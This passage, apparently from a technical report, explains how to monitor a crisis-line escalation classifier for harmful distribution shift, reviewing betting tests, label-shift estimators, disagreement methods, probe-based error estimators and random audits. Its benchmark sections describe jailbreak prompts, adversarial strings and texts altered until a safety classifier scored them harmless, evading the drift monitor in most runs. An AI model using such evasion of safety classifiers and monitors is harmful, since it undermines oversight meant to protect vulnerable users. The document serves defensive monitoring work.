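A calibrated threshold limits false alarms over a fixed period. A *betting test* limits them over any period, however long. Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on each message that the gate now escalates a larger share of traffic than before. Let *x*ₜ be 1 if the gate escalates the message and 0 if it doesn't, and let *μ*₀ be the share it escalated in the reference period. The gambler's wealth changes by the rule

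*W*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ × (1 + *b*ₜ(*x*ₜ − *μ*₀)),

where *b*ₜ is the size of the bet, small enough that wealth never becomes negative.

If the share is still *μ*₀, each bet is fair and average wealth stays at 1. By *Ville's inequality*, the probability that wealth ever reaches 1/*α* is then at most *α*. A monitor that raises an alarm when wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm. If a gambler could reach 20 units more than 5% of the time, they could stop there and finish with more than one unit on average, which is impossible in a fair game.

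In the baseline month *μ*₀ is 0.02465. With *b* = 1.054, an escalated message multiplies wealth by 2.03 and any other message multiplies it by 0.974. If the escalated share doubled to about 5%, wealth would typically grow by 1% per message and reach 20 after about 290 messages, or 13 minutes of traffic. In the changed month the share rises only from 2.465% to 2.473%. Even with the best possible bet, an alarm would take about 22 million messages, or nearly two years. CUSUM was faster on the same problem because it allowed one false alarm a year.

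The guarantee has two conditions that are easy to break. First, the gambler must choose each bet before seeing the message. An intermediate version of Leong's code let the current observation influence the bet. On a fair coin, that version gave a false alarm within 500 steps 40% of the time, compared with 0.7% after the correction. Second, the reference average must be right. In another of his simulations, the false-alarm rate over 500 messages was at most 0.8% with the true average but reached 4.5% with an average estimated from 500 scores. Over a long enough stream, even a tiny error in *μ*₀ can produce an alarm.

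The gambler also loses money during quiet periods. With the fixed bet above, 1,000 ordinary messages would typically reduce one unit to about 0.0003, and detecting the doubled share would then take about 1,100 messages instead of 290. The *Shiryaev–Roberts procedure* avoids this by starting a new gambler with one unit at every message and adding up all the gamblers' wealth. If it raises an alarm when the total reaches *c*, the average time to a false alarm is at least *c* messages. To guarantee an average of no more than one false alarm a year, the example service would set *c* to 12 million.

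### Separating harmful shifts from harmless ones

All of these monitors react to any change in the quantity they follow, even harmless ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test that reacts only when a model's error rate rises by more than a chosen tolerance. Staff label a sample of old messages and calculate an upper bound on the old error rate. They then label new messages as they arrive and update a lower bound on the current error rate, using a method that stays valid however often they check it. The alarm sounds when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever giving a false alarm is at most 5%.

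One experiment tested a neural network on altered images of handwritten digits, with the tolerance set at 10 percentage points. Moving the digits to a different position was consistently harmful, although to a person it looked like the mildest change. Other changes that were obvious to the eye did no consistent harm. In a test with foggy photographs, only the thickest fog was consistently harmful.

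An escalation gate rarely has the labels this test needs, because reviewers open only the escalated messages. Even with a label for every message, the gate's overall error rate would rise only from 2.02% to 2.10% in the changed month, because most of its errors are false positives. With a tolerance of even one percentage point, the test would not raise an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow different penalties for different errors, so a service could put nearly all the weight on misses, but it would still need labels for unescalated messages to find them.

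For traffic that keeps changing, their test follows the average error since monitoring began, so a long period of low error can hide a recent rise. Eleven months at 2% and a twelfth at 5% average only 2.25%. Starting a new test at every message solves this but gives a weaker guarantee about the average time between false alarms. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that a related method detects larger rises in error sooner, on average.

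*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines betting with an adjustment for harmless shifts. It gives each new labelled case a *conformal p-value*, which is roughly the share of reference cases on which the model was at least as wrong as on the new one. If nothing has changed, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A gambler who bets on small p-values multiplies their wealth by 1.5 − *p* at each case, so they gain 48% when the p-value is 0.02 and lose 40% when it is 0.9.

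The adjustment works by reweighting the reference cases to resemble the new ones. If a hospital starts to see more young patients, WATCH compares the model's current errors mainly with its past errors on young patients. A second betting test, which uses only the inputs and no labels, decides when the reweighting should begin. Together the two tests suggest a cause:

- If only the input test has detected a change, the shift is probably harmless.
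- If both have, the new inputs are probably too different from the old ones for reweighting to work.
- If only the main test has, the correct labels have probably changed, which is concept shift.

A rare new kind of message could make this diagnosis wrong. If too few of these messages arrived to affect the input test, an alarm from the main test would look like concept shift.

Prinster and colleagues tried WATCH on a survey of medical spending, where they changed the mix of people after the 500th of 3,000 new cases. The change made the model's prediction ranges slightly more reliable. An ordinary conformal test still raised an alarm, but WATCH did not. They also measured how quickly WATCH detected harmful concept shifts on three datasets, in comparison with the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas:

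| Average delay, in cases | WATCH, 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm | Podkopaev and Ramdas, same limit | WATCH, 20,000 cases between false alarms | Podkopaev and Ramdas, same limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was at least three times as fast under the stricter limit. Under the looser limit, it was only slightly faster on the medical data and no faster on the bicycle data. The older test also checks only whether errors have become more common, and may need more evidence for that reason. For the example service, 20,000 messages is only about 14 hours of traffic.

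The first four versions of the WATCH paper omitted a necessary condition from its main theorem. The corrected version adds the condition, which Prinster and colleagues say holds in the setting they tested, so their experimental results are unaffected. Like the older test, WATCH needs labels for new cases.

### A benchmark on safety classifiers

Leong's benchmark is the closest test to an escalation gate because it monitors, without labels, the scores of four classifiers that detect harmful prompts to chatbots. Two of them, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, are small models that Leong trained for the task. The other two, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, are language models with 8 and 9 billion parameters.

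Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts and continued with 300 prompts from one of five shifted collections:

- harmful prompts that GPT-4o had paraphrased
- harmful prompts rewritten in Singlish, a mixture of English and other languages spoken in Singapore
- harmful passages inside long harmless text
- real jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safeguards
- harmful prompts with a string of characters added to confuse a classifier

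The monitor used the KS statistic to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200 in the stream. Leong ran every combination of classifier, collection and window size 20 times, for a total of 800 runs. Each run had a control stream of 500 harmless prompts. A run counted as a success only if the alarm came after the shift began and the control stream raised no alarm.

Of the 800 runs, 694 (86.8%) succeeded. Every shifted stream eventually set off an alarm, so all 106 failures were false alarms. In 68 runs the alarm came before the shift, and in 45 the control set one off; 7 runs had both problems. The average delay in successful runs was 39.7 messages with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200. The table gives the average delay in messages for each combination and the share of runs in which the control raised an alarm.

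| Classifier | Paraphrases | Singlish | Long text | Jailbreaks | Added strings | Control alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28.4 | 32.2 | 24.5 | 23.5 | 36.5 | 9.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 34.6 | 33.2 | 29.6 | 24.8 | 25.3 | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.6 | 93.9 | 47.2 | 42.4 | 27.9 | 3.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 85.6 | 83.3 | 43.9 | 27.6 | 27.7 | 8.0% |

Detecting paraphrases took more than twice as long with the two large models as with DeBERTa, but detecting added strings took longest with DeBERTa. A service should therefore measure the detection delay for its own classifier rather than rely on a figure from another.

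These shifts were very large. The traffic changed at once from entirely harmless to mostly harmful, and with a window of 100 messages and a delay of 40, about 40% of the window came from the new traffic when the alarm sounded. Much of the change in scores probably came from classifiers correctly recognising harmful text. Leong says that the benchmark measures detection of a constructed change in scores, not loss of accuracy.

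The prompts had flaws. Between 14% and 20% of the paraphrases he checked were refusals by GPT-4o. The software also cut every shifted text to 1,000 characters, so in 200 of the 300 long texts the classifiers received only the harmless part. The jailbreaks were real, but he did not show that they were newer than the classifiers' training data.

The false-alarm rates would be too high for a busy service. The example service receives 500 messages about every 22 minutes, or 67 times a day. If the control rates held for each stretch of 500, it would have between one and six false alarms a day. The rates are uncertain, because one of the streams that Leong used to set the thresholds contained the same prompts as the controls.

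Leong also tested other monitors on smaller sets of streams. An MMD test on embeddings detected all 120 shifts in the first full window it checked, with false alarms in 0% to 10% of 30 quiet windows, depending on the classifier. A betting test also detected all 120, with an average delay of 35.7 messages, compared with 27.5 for KS using the same 500 reference scores. In an earlier version of the paper, Leong favoured the betting test for weak shifts, but KS had used only 100 reference scores in that comparison, and he withdrew the claim.

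That was one of 19 corrections to the previous public version. The paper is a preprint by a single author and reports 800 of the 3,600 runs he planned. He has published the code and most of the results. After he fixed an error in the KS calculation and repeated all 800 runs, the number of successes changed only from 693 to 694.

### Smaller shares of new messages

In a separate simulation, Leong mixed a constant share of shifted scores into ordinary ones, which makes it more relevant to detecting a new kind of message. He drew the shifted scores from a bell curve based on DeBERTa's scores for the paraphrases. Each stream had 5,000 messages. He set the thresholds using 50 streams with no shifted scores, aiming for false alarms in 5% of them, and tested 20 shifted streams at each mixing rate.

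| Monitor | Lowest mixing rate detected in at least 80% of streams | Delay at that rate | Delay at 12% | False alarms on other quiet streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS, window of 100 | 20% | 365 | 1,421 | 8% |
| CUSUM | 4% | 931 | 88 | 6% |
| EWMA | 4% | 917 | 97 | 4% |

At a mixing rate of 12%, KS detected the shift in only 55% of streams. It tests 100 messages at a time, so at a rate of 4% each test includes only a handful of new messages. CUSUM and EWMA keep evidence from earlier messages. At 4%, CUSUM raised its alarm after about 37 new messages had arrived. It might also detect shifts at lower rates, but Leong didn't test any below 4%.

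This comparison favours CUSUM enough to justify trying it, but the exact figures are uncertain. With 20 streams, a measured detection rate of 80% could reflect a true rate from 58% to 92%. Every monitor also started when the shift began, a time that the operators of a real service would not know.

The messages about stopping heart pills make up 0.1% of traffic, one-fortieth of 4%. For small shifts, the delay is roughly proportional to one over the square of the mixing rate, so the delay of 931 messages at 4% would grow to about 1.5 million messages, or six weeks of traffic. The gate would miss about 1,300 of the new messages in that time.

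Even this estimate is probably too optimistic. If 5% of 5,000-message streams raise a false alarm, the example service would have one every three days, and a threshold that raised fewer would take longer to cross. The simulated messages also changed the scores much more than the heart-pill messages would, because the gate scores most heart-pill messages as ordinary.

Another part of Leong's drift study shows how much this second point matters. He altered 22 harmful texts until DeBERTa scored them as harmless, then fed them to it repeatedly to fill the stream. The monitor missed the shift in 38 of 40 runs, even though the software had cut off the alteration in 4 of the texts.

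### Weekly cycles and harmless surges

A monitor calibrated on uniform traffic will also raise false alarms when harmless traffic is more varied. Leong tested this with 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources, including general conversation, computer code and creative writing. The false-alarm rate of KS with DeBERTa rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, then fell to 2.6% after he recalibrated the threshold on the mixed traffic. He had first removed every prompt that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative writing. A real service couldn't remove its false positives in advance, so its false-alarm rate might rise further.

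The results for CUSUM conflict. In one run, its false-alarm rate rose to nearly 100% on the mixed traffic, but in another run of the same experiment it rose only from 6.1% to 6.6%. Leong did not find out why, so CUSUM's advantage at low mixing rates may not hold on varied traffic.

Weekly cycles cause a similar problem. Suppose the example service escalates 2.30% of messages on weekdays and 2.88% at weekends, for an average near 2.465%. A weekend day then has about 960 escalations, nearly five standard deviations above the average of 822, and the CUSUM in the earlier table would raise an alarm every Saturday.

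To prevent this, staff can compare each Saturday with past Saturdays and feed only the difference into the monitor. The usual value for each day then comes from fewer observations, because a year has only 52 Saturdays and one New Year's Eve. Messages from the same conversation also tend to have similar scores, which makes daily totals vary more than if messages were independent. Leong suggests sampling across separate sessions to reduce this effect.

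A surge in messages can set off an alarm even when the gate's recall has not changed. In the earlier example of a fourfold surge after an election, daily escalations rise from about 820 to 2,900 because many worried people who are in no danger write in. Any monitor of the daily count would raise an alarm, which may be useful for staffing but is a false alarm about the gate.

Monitoring the share of messages escalated helps only partly. During that surge, the share falls from 2.47% to 2.19%, a drop of more than six times its daily standard deviation. This would trigger an alarm set for changes in either direction, but not one set only for increases. The surge could also hide a real problem by offsetting a slight rise in the share caused by a new kind of message.

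To handle harmless changes that last, Leong recommends a rolling reference sample, which replaces old messages with recent ones. This reduces false alarms but can hide a gradual change, so a service could run one monitor with a rolling reference and another with a fixed one. If only the monitor with the fixed reference raises an alarm, the change was probably gradual, and staff should read some of the recent messages before they accept the new traffic as normal.

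## Estimating missed messages without labels

A manager can't tell from a shift alarm how many high-risk messages the gate has missed. Some methods estimate this number from unlabelled messages, or at least detect that it has risen. Each method assumes something about how the new messages differ from the old ones, and a new kind of message can violate that assumption.

### Two services with the same messages

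In the changed month, 1,000 people wrote that they had stopped taking their heart pills. The gate missed 1,150 high-risk messages in total, including 900 of these. A second service could have the same gate and receive the same million messages, but have a policy that covers only suicide and self-harm. Under that policy the heart-pill messages are not high-risk, so the gate would have missed 250. A program that uses the texts and scores but has no new labels would give both services the same estimate, which would be wrong for at least one of them.

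Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even if a team knows the full joint distribution of old texts and labels and the full distribution of new texts, it can't determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new texts unless its assumptions leave only one possible *p*(*y* | *x*) for them. Covariate shift, the assumption that *p*(*y* | *x*) has not changed, meets this condition if every new text could also have occurred before. Label shift is another such assumption, but the two can give very different accuracy estimates from the same data.

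Suppose monthly escalations double from 24,650 to 49,300, and the service records only whether the gate escalated each message. Under covariate shift, escalated and unescalated messages are each as likely to be high-risk as they were before, so the gate misses about 244 high-risk messages. Under label shift, recall and the false-positive rate are unchanged, so there must now be about 31,500 high-risk messages, and the gate misses 1,575 of them.

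Reviewers could answer this question, because precision would be 19.3% in the first case and 60.7% in the second. But their verdicts provide much less information about the messages they never open.

### Working back from the number of escalations

Under label shift, a service can calculate prevalence from the share of messages that the gate escalates. Call this share *e*. High-risk messages contribute *r*π to it and ordinary ones contribute *f*(1 − π), where *r* is recall, *f* is the false-positive rate and π is prevalence:

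*e* = *r*π + *f*(1 − π).

The service has measured *r* and *f* on old labelled messages, and label shift means that they still apply. Only π is unknown, so

π = (*e* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) call this *black box shift estimation* and extend it to any number of classes. They credit epidemiologists with an early version in 1966. The method works even if the classifier is inaccurate or its scores aren't probabilities, as long as *r* and *f* differ and the old data include examples of every class.

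The formula works well when its assumption holds. If high-risk messages double to 10,000 after a disaster and their wording stays the same, the gate escalates 29,300 messages. The formula then gives (0.0293 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02), or 1.0%, which is correct.

In the changed month the gate escalates 24,730 messages, and the formula gives a prevalence of 0.51%, but the true prevalence is 0.60%. The service would conclude that it had received 5,086 high-risk messages and missed 254 of them, when it had actually received 6,000 and missed 1,150. The estimate is wrong because it uses the old recall of 0.95. The current recall of 0.808 would give the right answer, but a service that knew its current recall would already know how many messages it was missing.

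Collecting more messages doesn't fix this. Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true value as the samples grow, but their proof assumes label shift. The quality of the classifier also matters, because the formula divides any error in *e* by *r* − *f*. This makes the error about 8% larger for the example gate, and ten times as large for a weak gate with a recall of 0.30 and a false-positive rate of 0.20.

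The formula is also sensitive to small changes in the false-positive rate. If that rate rose from 2.0% to 2.1% and nothing else changed, the estimated prevalence would rise from 0.50% to 0.61%, a larger increase than the real one in the changed month. An escalation service can avoid this problem by dividing the number of confirmed high-risk messages by recall, since its reviewers label every escalated message. This gives 4,850 / 0.95, or 5,105 high-risk messages, which implies 255 misses. The estimate of misses is no better, though, because the calculation still uses the old recall.

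### Adding up the scores

Another approach uses the score of every message. It requires *calibrated* scores, meaning that 20% of messages scoring 0.2, for example, are high-risk. Most classifiers' scores aren't calibrated until developers fit a curve that converts them into probabilities.

With calibrated scores, the expected number of misses is the sum of the scores below the threshold, and the expected number of correct escalations is the sum of the scores above it. Suppose five messages score 0.60, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01, and the threshold is 0.15. The gate escalates the first two, which contain 0.90 high-risk messages on average. The other three contain 0.16 on average, so estimated recall is 0.90 / 1.06, or about 85%.

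Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, call this *confidence-based performance estimation*. They treat each message as a coin toss with its own probability, which lets them calculate a confidence interval as well as an estimate. In simulations with calibrated scores, their 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

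They also tested the method on eight real datasets, including hospital readmissions and unemployment. For each one, they trained a classifier and drew 1,000 samples of 500 cases from a shifted source. The average error in estimated recall ranged from 0.1 to 6.4 percentage points across the datasets. These averages make the method look more precise than it is, because some are so much smaller than the spread around them that overestimates and underestimates must have cancelled out. On the unemployment data, where only 5.2% of shifted cases were positive, the average error in recall was 0.7 points, but two standard deviations were 15 points. A monthly report based on one such sample would be nearly useless, although a service with more messages would have less random error.

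The largest failure was on the ASSISTments dataset. The classifier's true accuracy fell from 94.2% to 58.6% after the shift, but the estimate was about 31.6 points too high and would have shown only a small decline. The classifier's scores were no longer calibrated. Across the eight datasets, errors in estimated accuracy and precision closely tracked errors in calibration.

The heart-pill messages cause the same problem on a smaller scale. If the 900 missed ones each have a calibrated score of 0.01, together they add nine expected misses. Estimated misses rise from 250 to 259 and estimated recall stays at about 95%, while true recall is 80.8%. About 1% of the old messages that scored 0.01 were high-risk, but all 900 of the missed heart-pill messages are high-risk.

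Higher scores would not have helped much. In the baseline month the gate's precision is 19.3%, so the average calibrated score of an escalated message is 0.193, and the threshold can't be higher than that. Every unescalated message scores below 0.193, so 900 of them can add at most 174 expected misses. The method cannot fully count a large group of certain misses, because the gate only misses messages that get a low score.

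Reviewers' verdicts can show whether scores above the threshold are still calibrated, but the estimate of missed messages depends on scores below the threshold, where the service has no verdicts.

In *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025) developed an extension for covariate shift. It recalibrates the scores using old labelled cases, giving more weight to those that resemble the new traffic, and then adds them up as before. In *Confidence-based monitoring*, a presentation of the method, Kivimäki (2025) reports that it gave the best estimates of all the methods tested on more than 900 combinations of US census data and models. Kivimäki also warns that the method may not work under concept shift or when new inputs fall outside the range of the old ones, as a new kind of message does.

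### Counting the uncertain predictions

*Average thresholded confidence*, which Garg and colleagues introduced, estimates the error rate without treating scores as probabilities. Confidence here is the probability that the classifier assigns to its own answer, so a message scored 0.01 and judged ordinary has a confidence of 0.99. Using old labelled messages, the service finds the confidence level where the share of messages below it equals the classifier's error rate. In the baseline month the gate sorts 2.015% of messages wrongly, so the service would choose the level that 2.015% of messages fall below. If 3% fell below that level in a later month, the estimated error rate would be 3%.

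Garg and colleagues tested this method on shifted image and text datasets. Its estimates of accuracy were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. They chose the cut-off once, on the original data, and it worked well on many different shifts.

A gate is a harder case because its total error rate barely rises in the changed month. The service could set a separate cut-off for the unescalated messages, but the 900 heart-pill messages would still have high confidence, so the method would count them as correct.

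In *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (2025), Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues compared average thresholded confidence with a simple average of the confidence of all predictions. They simulated a classifier whose accuracy gradually fell from 89.7% to 83.8%. The simple average tracked the true accuracy, while average thresholded confidence increasingly underestimated it. But the simulated predictions were perfectly calibrated, which is ideal for a simple average, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better when calibration fails.

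### Looking for disagreement

A third source of information is whether several plausible classifiers agree about the new messages. Classifiers trained on the same labels tend to agree on familiar text because the labels constrain their answers. The labels constrain their answers less on unfamiliar text, so the classifiers may disagree.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use this idea in a method called D3M. It has three steps:

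1. Developers train a neural network whose last layer gives a range of plausible outputs for each case instead of a single output. The average of the range determines the network's actual prediction.
2. They draw many samples from held-out data without a shift. For each sample, they generate many alternative sets of predictions and record the largest share of cases on which any set differs from the actual predictions.
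3. After deployment, they do the same with a sample of recent cases. An alarm sounds if the largest disagreement is higher than, say, 90% of the values from the second step.

D3M needs no labels after training, and the service does not have to keep its training data. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with several other methods on three datasets where a shift was known to harm the classifier. The table gives the share of tests that raised an alarm when the false-alarm limit was 10%. Detectron is an older disagreement method that trains new models for every test. The last column gives results for a test that compares the distribution of the classifier's outputs before and after.

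| Data | Cases per test | D3M | Detectron | Test on outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records | 10 | 38% | 24% | 13% |
| Heart disease records | 50 | 69% | 82% | 46% |
| Photographs | 10 | 40% | 37% | 7% |
| Photographs | 50 | 74% | 83% | 12% |
| Tissue images | 10 | 89% | 97% | 16% |
| Tissue images | 50 | 99% | 96% | 87% |

Both disagreement methods did much better than the test on outputs, especially on the photographs, but D3M's results were unstable. On the heart disease records, its detection rate with 50 cases had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten training runs. With 20 cases, the rate averaged only 25%, which is lower than with 10.

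Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether D3M ignores harmless shifts. They trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days, then applied it to records from later half-years. Its performance barely fell, and D3M raised few alarms. They also trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with a growing share of patients outside that range. Performance fell clearly, and both D3M and the comparison methods detected the shift.

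In the three datasets in the table, every case in a test came from the shifted source, but a sample of 50 messages from the changed month would contain a heart-pill message only 5% of the time. With all million messages, the disagreement rate could rise by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if the alternative predictions differed on every heart-pill message.

D3M's alternative predictions would probably differ from the actual prediction for fewer messages. D3M varies only the last layer of the network, so all the alternatives rely on the same features of a message. Nguyen and colleagues found that the alternatives mostly agreed with the actual prediction. To get more variety, they drew each alternative prediction at random from the network's adjusted probabilities. With this sampling, a message that the network confidently treats as ordinary will produce relatively few disagreements. Their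 proof that D3M detects harmful shifts, like Garg and colleagues' result, also depends on assumptions about the shift.

### Training a second model to predict errors

A *trained error estimator* is a model that predicts whether another model's answer is wrong. To build one for a gate, staff label a set of old messages, including some the gate did not escalate, record whether each decision was correct, and train the estimator on those records. The estimator then predicts which of the gate's decisions on new messages are wrong, without new labels.

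*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou et al., 2024) uses such an estimator. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes the method as an extension of Podkopaev and Ramdas's test for harmful shifts, which needs labels for new cases. The method avoids this need by monitoring the share of cases that the estimator flags as likely to have a high error, instead of the errors themselves. However, the reliability of its alarms depends on the estimator, which may be as wrong about a new kind of message as the gate is.

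An estimator could do better than the gate if it uses information that the gate's score leaves out. Sandoval and Topcu tested this on Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Beaver, three classifiers that read a user's message with a chatbot's reply and judge the pair safe or unsafe. A "safe" verdict corresponds to a message that a gate does not escalate.

All three are adapted language models, which turn a text into a list of several thousand numbers before giving a verdict. Sandoval and Topcu trained *probes* (here, logistic regression models) to predict from these numbers whether the verdict is wrong. The numbers may contain information about the text that the developers never trained the classifier to use.

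They trained separate probes for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts because a wrong safe verdict misses something harmful, while a wrong unsafe verdict blocks something harmless. Using two probes gave better results than a single shared one in all 60 comparisons. Average gains in agreement with the policy ranged from 0.8 to 5.3 percentage points.

If a probe estimates that a verdict is probably wrong, the system reverses it. The table shows the share of missed unsafe items that these reversals caught, for probes that used the internal numbers and for probes that used only the classifier's score. The last column shows how often the system agreed with human labels before and after corrections by the probes that used the internal numbers.

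| Dataset and classifier | Misses caught, internal numbers | Misses caught, score only | Agreement with people, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama Guard 3 | 70.3% | 22.4% | 89.2% → 92.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, WildGuard | 38.3% | 5.9% | 91.7% → 92.3% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Beaver | 80.6% | 69.9% | 81.3% → 91.6% |
| WildGuardMix, Llama Guard 3 | 34.6% | 9.9% | 95.0% → 94.6% |
| WildGuardMix, WildGuard | 29.1% | 3.1% | 98.7% → 95.7% |
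| WildGuardMix, Beaver | 54.6% | 44.5% | 90.3% → 93.8% |

The difference between the two middle columns is the best evidence that a missed message can still be found despite its low score. Many misses had confident scores, but a probe using the classifier's internal numbers still found some of them. A probe that used only the words and letter sequences in the text caught fewer misses than the internal probe in all six cases.

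To use this method, a service must be able to read the classifier's internal numbers. A service that rents its classifier from another company may receive only a score, which would limit it to the weaker kind of probe. The corrections can also raise the false-positive rate. For Llama Guard 3 on PKU-SafeRLHF, they raised it from 4.9% to 8.0%. In the example service, an increase of that size would add about 31,000 messages a month for reviewers to read, which is more than they read in a month now.

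GPT-5-Nano, a language model, produced the labels behind the two middle columns by applying a written policy. It also labelled the probes' training data, so if it consistently mislabels some kind of message, the probes can learn the mistake and the test will count it as a success. People produced the labels behind the last column, which makes it a partial check. By that measure, four combinations improved and two got worse. For WildGuard on WildGuardMix, disagreements with people rose from 1.3% to 4.3%.

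Sandoval and Topcu note that agreement with people mostly moved towards the judge's own level, which is 93.0% on this dataset. This would be expected if the probes learned to copy the judge. Copying the judge helps a weak classifier but can harm a strong one. WildGuard's starting figure is probably too high, because its developers had trained it on part of this data. A crisis line whose correct answers come from trained counselors should therefore test the corrected gate against the counselors' judgments before relying on a language model's.

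### An alarm based on probable errors

Sandoval and Topcu also use the probes to monitor traffic. For each kind of verdict, the system counts how many have an estimated probability of being correct below 0.5, and how many below 0.95. The first 2,000 items establish the usual rates. After that, four running totals, two for each kind of verdict, grow when their rates are higher than usual and shrink when they are normal, much like a CUSUM. The system raises an alarm when any total crosses its threshold.

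They chose the thresholds by replaying clean traffic 4,000 times, and allowed a 30% chance of a false alarm in 19,000 items. They then tested the monitor with Llama Guard 3 on WildGuardMix. They removed ten categories of harm, such as fraud, violence and mental health, from the probes' training data. In each test, they mixed one of these categories into clean traffic, raising its share steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. They ran ten tests per category.

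| Monitor | Shifts detected, of 100 | Median mixing rate at the alarm | Alarms in 90 clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable errors | 100 | 11.5% | 14 |
| KS test on scores | 100 | 13.4% | 0 |
| Average thresholded confidence | not reported | not reported | 90 |

The monitor of probable errors detected every shift, including shifts to categories that its probes had never seen. Its median alarm came after about 420 items of the new category, compared with about 570 for the KS test. This small lead may not be real. The KS test raised no alarms in the clean runs, so it used none of its 30% allowance for false alarms, and a lower threshold might have let it react sooner. It also checked traffic in blocks, which adds some delay. If a service only needs an alarm, this evidence gives it little reason to prefer the probes to the much simpler KS test.

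Average thresholded confidence failed because the clean traffic was not quite uniform. The share of low-confidence items was 6.1% in the part used for calibration and 7.3% in the rest, and the monitor flagged the difference as a shift every time.

Fourteen alarms in 90 clean runs is within the limit that Sandoval and Topcu set, but the limit was generous. The example service receives 19,000 messages in about 14 hours, so at that rate it would have about two false alarms a week.

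The heart-pill messages make up 0.1% of traffic, a rate that the tests exceeded within the first 70 items. Whether a monitor of probable errors could detect them depends on how rarely the probes flag ordinary messages. Suppose the "safe" probe flagged 270 of the 900 missed messages. If it normally flagged 0.1% of unescalated messages, or about 970 a month, random variation would have a standard deviation of 31, and 270 extra flags would be obvious. If it normally flagged 5%, or about 49,000, the standard deviation would be about 220, and the extra flags would be hard to distinguish from chance. An estimator that flags many missed messages but few ordinary ones can therefore reduce the dilution that makes most tests on the whole traffic fail.

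The calculation assumes that the probe recognises some of the new messages, and the experiment is weak evidence for that. The ten categories were new to the probes, but they came from the same dataset as the training examples and probably share some of their style. Each category also arrived alone and increased at a steady pace. Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that they have not tested the method on naturally occurring shifts and the monitor can miss changes that leave its counts the same. If a probe is as confident about a new kind of message as the classifier is, the count of probable errors does not rise.

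### Updating the probes after an alarm

After an alarm, the system tries to repair the probes and leaves the classifier as it is. The language-model judge labels 300 recent items, which the system uses to train and calibrate new probes. It then tests them on another 300 labelled items. It accepts the update if, compared with before the shift, recall has fallen by no more than five percentage points and the false-positive rate has risen by no more than five. If the update fails, the system can add 300 labels at a time, up to a total of 1,200, or 1,500 including the test items. If the update still fails, the last resort is to retrain the classifier.

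Of 100 such episodes, 79 ended with an accepted update, 64 of them on the first attempt. The median number of labels used was 600. In mental health, the category closest to a crisis line's work, 8 of 10 episodes succeeded. When Sandoval and Topcu repeated the experiment with all the labels their data could supply, up to about 3,700, 87 episodes succeeded. More labels did not help in the other 13, possibly because of limits on what a simple probe can learn from the classifier's internal numbers.

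Recall rose in 44 of the 79 episodes with an accepted update, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8, with a median gain of 1.4 percentage points. In many of these episodes, the old probes may already have met the standard.

The test was also small: in one episode, only 47 of the 300 items were unsafe, so each one missed lowered recall by about two points. The standard error of recall was between 3 and 7 points, about as large as the tolerance, so some of the results must have been due to chance. Sandoval and Topcu retrained the classifier in one of the failed episodes. Retraining raised its recall by 6.3 points, but also produced too many false positives in four of five runs until they fitted new probes. On a larger test of 2,820 items, however, the original classifier met the standard without any probes, so it may not have needed retraining.

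In five further experiments, several new categories arrived one after another. The system accepted 12 updates in total. Three experiments ended when it could not repair the probes, and two ended when a new category set off no alarm. After each update, the system added the latest category to what it treated as normal traffic. In one of the two experiments that ended without an alarm, harmful categories already made up 54% of that traffic. Without an alarm there was no audit, so nobody could tell how much harm the gate had let through.

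Repairing the classifier also requires examples of the new category. If the category makes up 11.5% of items, a random audit of 300 contains about 35 examples. At 0.1%, the rate of the heart-pill messages, the audit would contain none 74% of the time.

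## Reviewing a sample of the messages that were not escalated

A service can also measure its misses directly by having people read a random sample of the messages that the gate let through. If every unescalated message is equally likely to be selected, the share of misses in the sample will on average match the share among all unescalated messages, regardless of how the traffic has changed or how the gate scored the messages. This assumes that reviewers label the messages correctly.

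Suppose reviewers read *n* of the *U* unescalated messages and find *k* misses, and that they have already confirmed *C* high-risk messages among the escalated ones. Then

estimated misses = *Uk*/*n*, and estimated recall = *C*/(*C* + *Uk*/*n*).

Misses are hard to find by random sampling because they are rare. In the baseline month, 250 of the 975,350 unescalated messages are misses, or 0.026%. In the changed month, when 1,000 people write that they have stopped taking their heart pills, the rate is 0.118%. A random sample of 3,000 unescalated messages adds about 12% to the reviewers' workload and contains an average of 0.8 misses before the change and 3.5 after it.

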